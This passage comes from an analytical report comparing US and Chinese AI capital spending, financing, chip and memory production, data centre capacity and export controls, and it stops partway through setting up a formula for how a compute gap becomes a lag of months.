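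Forecasts for 2027 differ on whether China will narrow the gap in percentage terms. Rhodium expects Chinese capex to grow 39% to $193 billion, which would be about 19% of the nearly $1 trillion that Moody's thinks the American hyperscalers could spend. Moody's itself forecasts at most $165 billion for China, which would be less than 17%. On either forecast, the gap in dollars grows from roughly $660 billion to more than $800 billion.

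### Why private investment gives 23 to 1

Private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (Stan, 2026).

Private investment is money that investors put into AI companies, for example when a venture capital fund buys part of a start-up. It doesn't include what an established company spends from its own profits, so it misses most of what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spend on AI. It also missed DeepSeek until May 2026, when the company took outside money for the first time and raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The American figure also leaves out corporate capital spending, including Google's, but OpenAI and Anthropic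 depend on outside investors. The measure therefore captures the funding of two of the three leading American laboratories but very little of their main Chinese rivals' funding.

Stanford's figure also leaves out most state money, so its researchers cautioned that it probably understates China's total, Business Today reported. Chinese governments invest through guidance funds, which are public funds that buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. According to a Chinese summary of the Rhodium report on the business site Huxiu, guidance funds and other government investment vehicles have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Direct government investment has made up about 30% in AI cloud services, while private investors have provided most of the money for models and applications.

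Adding state money would raise China's total, perhaps by a lot, but most of the increase would be money for chipmakers. It would not show that Moonshot or Z.ai has much more to spend on training than the private figures suggest.

The ratio has probably changed since 2025 as well. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure includes share sales on the stock market, which Stanford's measure of private investment would not count. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), AI companies in the capital raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 30% of the national total. This implies a national total of up to about 315 billion yuan ($47 billion), nearly four times Stanford's figure for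 all of 2025. The city may well use a broader definition of an AI company, but it seems clear that Chinese investment has risen.

American fundraising has grown too. Anthropic's stock market listing raised more than $80 billion, according to Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. That is more than half of Rhodium's estimate for all Chinese AI capital spending in 2026.

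Adding private investment to capex to get a total would count some computing power twice. When investors give Anthropic money, Anthropic spends much of it renting computers from hyperscalers, which bought those computers with their own capex.

### Does Chinese money go further?

Goldman Sachs argues that spending figures make China look weaker than it is. It expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to spend about $100 billion in 2026, about 13% of the more than $750 billion it expected five American companies to spend. Yet by mid-2025 China's data centre capacity was already 60% of America's. Goldman attributes this to China building data centres much more cheaply and to the state leading a large part of the spending. The government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks, including data centres, from 2026 to 2030.

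Moody's also found that China builds more cheaply, partly because land and construction cost less. But chips and servers usually account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, and Chinese buyers can be at a disadvantage in buying them. Stan reported that sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace have listed one of Nvidia's AI servers for nearly $3 million, about eight times the American price. Few companies will pay that much to equip a whole data centre, but the listing suggests that low building costs do not make AI computing cheap.

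The state plan's two trillion yuan over five years is only about $60 billion a year. Adding all of it to Goldman's $100 billion would raise China's share from 13% to 21%. But some of the money is likely to pass through the state telecom operators, which Rhodium's total already includes, so adding the plan is a better correction to Goldman's figure than to Rhodium's.

Comparing capacity with capex is also a little misleading, because capacity is everything a country has built over many years, including data centres for ordinary websites, whereas capex is one year's purchases. The capacity figures are uncertain too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count put China at a little over 40% of American capacity. China probably does get more building for its money,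 but the 60% figure is weak evidence of how much AI computing it can buy.

| Source and measure | Year | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, AI capex against data centre investment | 2026 | $139 billion, 13 companies and probably ByteDance | About $800 billion | 17% |
| Moody's, capex of large technology companies | 2026 | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion, six companies | 18–21% |
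| Goldman Sachs, capex of hyperscalers | 2026 | About $100 billion, four companies | Over $750 billion, five companies | 13% |
| Stanford, private investment in AI | 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 4% |
| Goldman Sachs, data centre capacity of all kinds | Mid-2025 | – | – | 60% |

Rhodium's 17% seems the best single figure for comparing how much the two countries spend on the means to train and run models, though ByteDance makes a range of perhaps 12–26% plausible. Stanford's 4% is more useful for judging how easily a start-up can find investors.

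### Who pays for the building

Large technology companies in both countries used to fund their data centres comfortably from their other businesses, but this year's plans have nearly used up that money. Rhodium calculated the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which is the cash left after running their businesses and paying for capex. It was $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, the combined figure for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu went from 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) to minus 16 billion yuan.

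American companies have covered the shortfall mostly by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The same five companies raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025.

Chinese technology giants use bank loans and share sales instead. Alibaba sold $10.2 billion of new shares in August. In September, ByteDance arranged a three-year loan of $29.6 billion, with the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan as coordinators, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026). ByteDance can support a lot of debt, since it earned roughly $50 billion in 2025. But its profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 while revenue grew by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

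Chinese companies avoid bonds even though interest rates on them are low. In 2025, Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds, while the five American companies paid an average of 4.4% on theirs. Rhodium's explanation, as Huxiu summarises it, is that banks require less disclosure than bond investors and like data centres as collateral. The habit may be changing. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026), Tencent was considering a bond issue of up to $5 billion in October.

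Start-ups such as Moonshot have no e-commerce profits and few buildings to use as collateral for loans, so they depend on selling shares, which was easy for most of 2026. By August, investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion, about 50 times its yearly revenue, and DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. Investors who pay 163 times revenue are betting on growth or a later stock market listing, and either bet can quickly go wrong. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares has fallen 43% since late July, according to Stan. The best-known companies can still raise money, as DeepSeek was doing in October when it sought at least $11.9 billion more, but weaker ones may struggle.

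The Chinese state could step in. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* recounts how it has used public money to build up whole industries, including solar panels and electric vehicles. A national AI fund joined DeepSeek's funding round in May, and state-backed investors supply most of the new venture capital, according to Caixin. Even in 2027, the AI industry will account for only about 1.5–2% of all investment in China, so the country could afford to spend more.

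Rhodium doubts that this support will reach the laboratories. It expects even a more aggressive state programme to favour chips, and the evidence so far mostly supports this view. State banks have begun to offer "token loans", based on how much text a company's models process, but Caixin reported that a typical loan is for several million yuan, or less than about $1 million. Some in Beijing also worry about waste. An official Communist Party publication has warned against data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026).

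### What the models earn

Revenue from AI models falls far short of construction costs in both countries. Rhodium put the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models (current subscriptions and other regular income, scaled up to a year) at about $10.7 billion. ByteDance had about $4 billion of it, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Moonshot $1 billion and DeepSeek $0.5 billion. OpenAI had $40 billion and Anthropic $65 billion, together about ten times the Chinese total.

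Chinese model revenue thus covers less than 8% of China's AI capital spending this year. The US figure is roughly 13% counting only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and the true figure is higher because Google and others also sell AI. American companies are in a better position, but they too are investing mostly in expectation of future income.

Chinese developers earn little partly because their prices are low. A standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, compared with $2–4 on the best Claude models. Chinese consumers are also used to free services. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions.

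Open weights hold prices down further, because other cloud companies can run the same model and undercut its developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash in August, and by November about 20 other providers were charging less for it than Z.ai, according to Stan. Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

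Companies also earn money from AI in ways that model revenue does not include, however. Tencent's advertising income rose 22% in the second quarter, and the company credited AI with making its advertisements more effective. 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), an AI-written summary of research by the investment bank Jefferies, argues on this basis that American cloud companies may be taking the greater risk, because they need customers to pay for AI directly, while Tencent and Alibaba can recover the cost through advertising and shopping.

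This is true of Microsoft's cloud business, but less so of Google and Meta, which also rely on advertising, or of Amazon, which also has a retail business. The Chinese companies' financial cushion is also shrinking. Adjusted profit at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell 44% in its last financial year, largely because of a price war. Chinese hyperscalers earn 90–95% of their revenue at home, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, so weak household spending in China hurts them directly.

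### Will China run out of money before it runs out of chips?

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks that finance "will be probably more decisive" in the long run than American export controls on chips, the usual starting point for discussions of China's weakness in AI. If he is right, looser export controls would help China less than many people expect.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to support this view in a meeting with investors this summer. "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models available right now," he said, according to a leaked transcript. His reasoning, according to minutes that Zhang described in July, was that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, while China's most advanced had tens of billions. Training costs rise with active parameters, so a model with ten times as many is much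 more expensive to train. DeepSeek could not have paid for a model of that size even if it had spent all its new funding on compute. The company has not confirmed the minutes.

But the same minutes can also be cited as evidence against Wright. Liang blamed the gap with the United States on a lack of computing resources, and blamed that lack on both export restrictions and lower investment. These two causes are hard to separate because a chip shortage makes computing more expensive. If Chinese buyers pay several times the American price for a server, even a well-funded company may be unable to afford a big training run.

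In 2025 and early 2026, the large Chinese companies seemed to be limited more by a lack of chips than by a lack of money. They seemed to have money left over or customers they could not serve, whereas companies short of money would have passed up chips they could have bought. Tencent's capital spending declined in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. In the first quarter of 2026, demand for domestic AI computing power grew 417% while supply grew 128%, according to Caixin. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba stopped or limited new subscriptions at times between April and July, so the chip shortage was also costing them revenue.

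Chip supply improved during 2026 as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC increased production. From April to June, capex at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was about double its level a year earlier, and their combined free cash flow for the first half of the year was negative. Alibaba and ByteDance then raised outside money in August and September. This fits with funding becoming the tighter limit once chips are easier to buy, although the limits on subscriptions show that chips were still scarce at the time. Shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips, which began in August, should ease the shortage further, though perhaps not for long. In November, the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as facing a clampdown from both the US government and their American rivals.

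Wright's claim seems right about start-ups but premature about the largest companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably lack the money for the largest training runs even if they could buy any chip at the American price. ByteDance can borrow $29.6 billion at once, and Moody's notes that Chinese cloud companies still hold sizable cash reserves. For companies like these, chips have been the tighter limit so far, and money would become the tighter one only if chip supply improved for several years while profits stayed weak.

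### If American money dries up

The United States could also run into financing problems despite its lead. American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do, but they have funded much of the recent growth by borrowing. Morgan Stanley estimated that capital expenditure now uses nearly 100% of the large American companies' operating cash flow, up from an average of about 40% over the past decade. They therefore have to fund any further growth in spending with savings or money from investors.

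The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, describes AI financing as a risk to the whole financial system. The Bank expects hyperscalers to more than double their AI-related bond issues to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also estimates that hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, is just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Share prices have fallen sharply, but the Bank thinks they still look high on some measures and depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

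Lenders were already becoming choosier in the summer. In February, investors placed orders for almost $5 of bonds for every dollar that the big technology companies issued. By July, orders had fallen to less than $2, and Amazon had to pay slightly more interest to sell the longest-dated part of a $25 billion issue.

At the pace of early 2026, the five big American companies borrow about $326 billion a year. If they lost access to new debt and cut their spending by the same amount, American investment would fall from about $800 billion to $474 billion. By this rough calculation, China's $139 billion would rise from 17% to 29% of the American level with no change in Chinese spending.

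This is close to a worst case. The American companies hold hundreds of billions of dollars in cash and securities, and Moody's thinks they could keep up high spending for 12–24 months without serious damage to their credit. Anthropic has the proceeds of its listing. Companies also can't easily cancel many of their leases and purchases, which would slow any cut in spending but worsen the financial strain.

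Chinese developers could even help cause such a reversal. OpenAI and Anthropic each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of their customers, and large companies such as AT&T and Airbnb are reportedly using cheap open models more. If Chinese open-weight models took enough of this business, American laboratories would have less money to pay the hyperscalers, which would then find it harder to justify their debts.

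A fall in AI shares would probably hurt China too. Its start-ups depend on the stock market even more than American ones do, and Moonshot gets more than half of its revenue from abroad. The state telecom operators and companies whose banks are willing to keep lending could probably continue building for longer. The spending gap might well shrink in such a crash, mostly because the United States spends more and so has more to cut.

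## How money becomes computing power

American companies spend about six times as much as Chinese ones on data centres and the chips inside them. How much computing power this money buys depends on a chain of suppliers. They have to design a chip, manufacture it, attach fast memory to it, put it in a building, supply electricity and write software that keeps it in use, and a shortage at any step holds up the rest. China has plenty of electricity and many buildings, but its supply of chips is weak, especially the memory attached to them.

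### What a billion dollars buys

Nvidia designs most of the chips that American developers use, and Huawei is China's leading designer. In a September report, Epoch AI compared Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's B300. At 4-bit precision, which is low but suits running a finished model, the B300 can perform 13.5 × 10^15 operations a second and the Ascend 2 × 10^15. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

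Huawei's chips are cheaper, which narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumed prices of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend. At those prices, $1 billion buys 25,000 B300s or 50,000 Ascends, and the B300s have about 3.4 times the combined speed. But Chinese companies can rarely buy a B300 at the American price. At the eightfold mark-up in the second-hand listing mentioned earlier, $1 billion would buy only about 3,100 B300s, with less than half the combined speed of the Ascends. A Chinese company that prefers Nvidia chips may therefore still get more computing power for its money from Huawei's.

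The Ascend price is a guess and may be too high. Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips. That works out to only about $8,000 per chip, although the average includes weaker models.

Memory bandwidth also matters, because a chip generating text often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. But Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier, so the real gap is probably wider than the gap in specifications. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Chan testified that such systems perform well but use more power for the same work.

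### Manufacturing

Neither Nvidia nor Huawei makes most of its own chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei depends increasingly on SMIC in Shanghai. American pressure has stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC therefore has to use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

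Defects also limit how large a chip SMIC can make. If they fall at random on the silicon, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of pieces of area A that have no defect is roughly

yield = e^(−DA).

Huawei's main chip of 2025 used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, this change would raise the share of usable pieces from 26% to 45%. The smaller pieces have less room for circuits, which is partly why the Ascend 950 is slow.

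In April, Chan called manufacturing China's main bottleneck. The research firm SemiAnalysis had been more optimistic, forecasting that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors. If that is right, Huawei can get enough processors, and the main bottleneck is something other than processor production.

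The United States is vulnerable here too, because its best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. But China also depends on foreign chips and parts, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

### Memory and Huawei's output

The tighter limit is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. South Korean companies supplied the HBM in Huawei's leading 2025 chip. Chinese HBM is scarce and about two generations behind. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

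| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these 1.5 million chips have Chinese-made HBM. Half use slower memory, which works for reading a user's prompt but slows the model down when it writes its answer. About a third need foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

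Researchers compare chip output in H100-equivalents, where a chip rated at twice the speed of an H100 counts as two. Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will sell 23 million. Huawei's output will therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's sales, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

Chinese companies other than Huawei also design AI chips. Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 this year, and Huawei accounted for only about half of domestic chip sales in 2025. If Huawei also accounts for half of the computing power, Chinese designers together would produce about 8% as much as Nvidia. This comparison leaves out other US designers of AI chips, such as Google and Amazon.

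Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of its next two generations, but its share could still fall. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 and would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Forecasts of factory output two years ahead are often wrong, but this one would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to catch up.

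### Buildings and electricity

The gap in data centres is much smaller. Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted over 24 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 GW in the United States. Chinese builders have about 20 GW more scheduled and about 30 GW announced. They routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months.

China's older data centres are often a poor fit for AI. Their owners built them for customers who rented a few racks, whereas American companies have for years built campuses of several hundred megawatts. China can therefore have high vacancy rates and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time.

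Electricity seems to constrain the United States more than China. Everlyn and colleagues describe China as largely free of power constraints, labour shortages and public protests. China's grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) from 2026 to 2030, or about a trillion yuan a year. That is slightly more than Rhodium estimates for all Chinese AI capital spending in 2026.

Cheap and plentiful power only partly makes up for China's less efficient chips. Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for its Rubin chips as for the previous generation. American operators who are short of power can get more computing from the same supply by buying new chips, an option most Chinese operators don't have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

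The United States has about 50% of the world's data centre capacity and China about 22%, according to SemiAnalysis figures. Their shares of AI compute are much further apart.

### Each country's share of AI compute

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. These October 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, based mainly on customs records, are probably the best available.

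Other estimates start from sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company statements and analysts' research to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, then converts the totals to H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speed at 8-bit precision and ignores memory and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the limit. Chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI guessed that about 16 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

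Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the number the country had bought legally or made. Because investigators miss many cases, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest large flows, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. On the median estimate, about a third of China's roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents were smuggled.

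Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes computing power they rent from cloud companies abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A ChinaTalk colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and got almost the same number, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

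China has roughly 10% of the world's AI compute within its borders, or 12–14% including what it rents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of what was running worldwide.

| Link in the chain | United States | China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a leading chip, 4-bit | 13.5 × 10^15 per second | 2 × 10^15 per second | 7 times |
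| Density of transistors | 224 million per mm² (made in Taiwan) | 113 million per mm² | 2 times |
| Usable HBM, Nvidia against Huawei | – | – | 73 times |
| Chip output in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | 23 million H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 26 times |
| Data centre capacity | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2.3 times |
| AI compute located in the country | 72% of world | About 10% of world | 7 times |

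The sevenfold gap in compute is close to the sixfold gap in spending, although the spending figure covers only 2026 and the compute figure covers everything since 2022. Chinese companies have apparently bought nearly as much compute per dollar as American companies. Because Huawei produces so little, they could do this only by getting many American chips.

China may not keep its current share of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia is selling 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025, so China needs a large supply of new chips just to maintain its share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the share will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031, but the 11% figure measures chips by the power they draw. A country with less efficient chips could increase its share of power while its share of computing fell.

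### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

American rules decide which of these chips Chinese companies can get legally. They have changed direction more than once.

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, added more chips and more countries to close loopholes, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised.
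- December 2024: In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and also restricted HBM.
- January 2025: The outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- During 2025: Washington tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China, and official exports paused.
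- January 2026: BIS began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them.
- May 2026: BIS (2026) issued guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences.
- August 2026: Nvidia began to ship H200s to China.
- November 2026: BIS restricted the renting of American chips in overseas data centres.

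The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so it is old by American standards, but it is still about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows Nvidia to ship China at most half as many H200s as it ships to American customers. It also requires buyers to screen their customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

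H200 sales to China were slow to start, partly because of Beijing. By May, according to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing had told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Together, these rules left Chinese companies almost nowhere to use the chips. Shipments began in August, so Beijing has presumably made exceptions.

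The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours the controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also roughly double the computing power ChinaTalk thinks China has now.

### The rule on renting overseas

Until November, Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad, most often in Southeast Asia. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 GW, not counting hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If that report is right, Kimi K3, which some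 headlines treated as the end of the American lead, depended on American chips that its developer, Moonshot, could not have imported.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which equals about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit applies to the combined compute that a data centre provides to all such customers, and linked data centres count as one.

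A company can do useful research on 750 H100s, but it can't use them to train a large model in a reasonable time. Repeating Alibaba's training run for Qwen3-Max on them would take about 19 months if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt. And it makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had already suspended some of their advanced orders and steered them towards much older processes.

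How much overseas computing China will lose depends on enforcement. BIS could grant many licences, or operators could split Chinese customers among unlinked data centres. The rule is also open to public comment until January.

### First effects

Two Reuters reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, describe the first reactions. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, says that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is unlikely to have caused the first delay, because it took effect only in November. One source attributed that delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation.

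Moonshot warned that losing all access to overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Six extra months between models could put Moonshot six months further behind just before each launch. This is the worst case, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful.

The largest companies are changing their budgets, according to the second Reuters report, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on its in-house chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance will spend more on its own designs and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has decided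 how much to move.

China's cloud companies may have trouble spending the money. At $20,000 a chip, half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy about 105,000 Ascends, or 7% of the number Huawei is making this year, and Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips abroad. Reuters' sources said Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and the sources expect AI investment by China's cloud companies to slow. One said Tencent's total spending will probably fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data centre capacity, which is slightly less than China's total today. Rhodium's September forecast that Chinese capital spending will grow 39% next year therefore looks too high.

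Some of the computing that Chinese companies give up will go to their rivals. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. One index of B300 rental prices fell 7% between the end of October and late November.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to most of the figures above. China is furthest behind at the links the controls target, chips and memory, and closest where they don't apply. Chinese executives also say the controls hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China."

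Some supporters exaggerate how far Huawei trails Nvidia, though. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would need about 13 times its 2026 output to make half of what Nvidia is selling this year. Huawei is still years away from an increase of that size.

Critics answer that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chan accepts that they slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, followed by 800,000 in 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million this year. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from a claimed 95% in 2022 to 55%, while Chinese suppliers have reached 41%. SMIC is testing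 an older type of circuit-printing machine made in China, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine that is probably years from commercial use.

This growth is real, but it is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it looks, because Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's output would have been far smaller without them.

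It is also unclear how much of China's effort would end if the controls were lifted. Beijing set out to lead the world in chips in 2014, long before the first controls on AI chips, and this year it discouraged companies from using Nvidia hardware in China even when Washington was willing to allow the sales. But the controls give Chinese chipmakers large customers with no better option, which subsidies cannot easily do. Tencent's budget for 2027 is an example.

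Another objection is that the controls have failed at their main purpose. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts in late 2022 put the American lead at three years or more, and that by July 2026 it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. "Weeks" was too short even then, but the lead certainly shrank while the controls were in force. It might have shrunk further without them. Chinese companies could also rent or smuggle the chips they weren't allowed to import, so the past four years are mostly evidence of how well leaky controls work. The November rule is the first serious attempt to close the largest leak.

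The controls have probably preserved the American lead in compute and should continue to until about 2030, unless China obtains much more memory or the United States sells it millions of H200s. After that, Chan's argument gets stronger, because Chinese factories will have had years of guaranteed demand. People who expect AI to become decisive this decade therefore have more reason to support strict controls than people who expect a longer contest.

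## Why a large spending gap can become a lag of months

The United States spends nearly six times as much as China on AI data centres, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. This is largely because developers at the frontier multiply their effective computing power by ten or more every year, so a competitor with a sixth of that power has roughly what they had less than a year ago.

### A formula for the lag

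Algorithmic efficiency measures how far a given amount of compute goes. If new methods let a developer reach the same test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that doubles its compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute.

A simple formula illustrates how a gap in compute turns into a lag. It is not a forecast, and it rests on four assumptions.

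- The leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and k equals the ratio of their capital spending.
- Both sides' compute grows at rate c and their algorithmic efficiency at rate a. These rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so fourfold growth means c = ln 4, or 1.39.
- The follower learns each new method d years after the leader.
- Two models with the same effective compute are equally capable.

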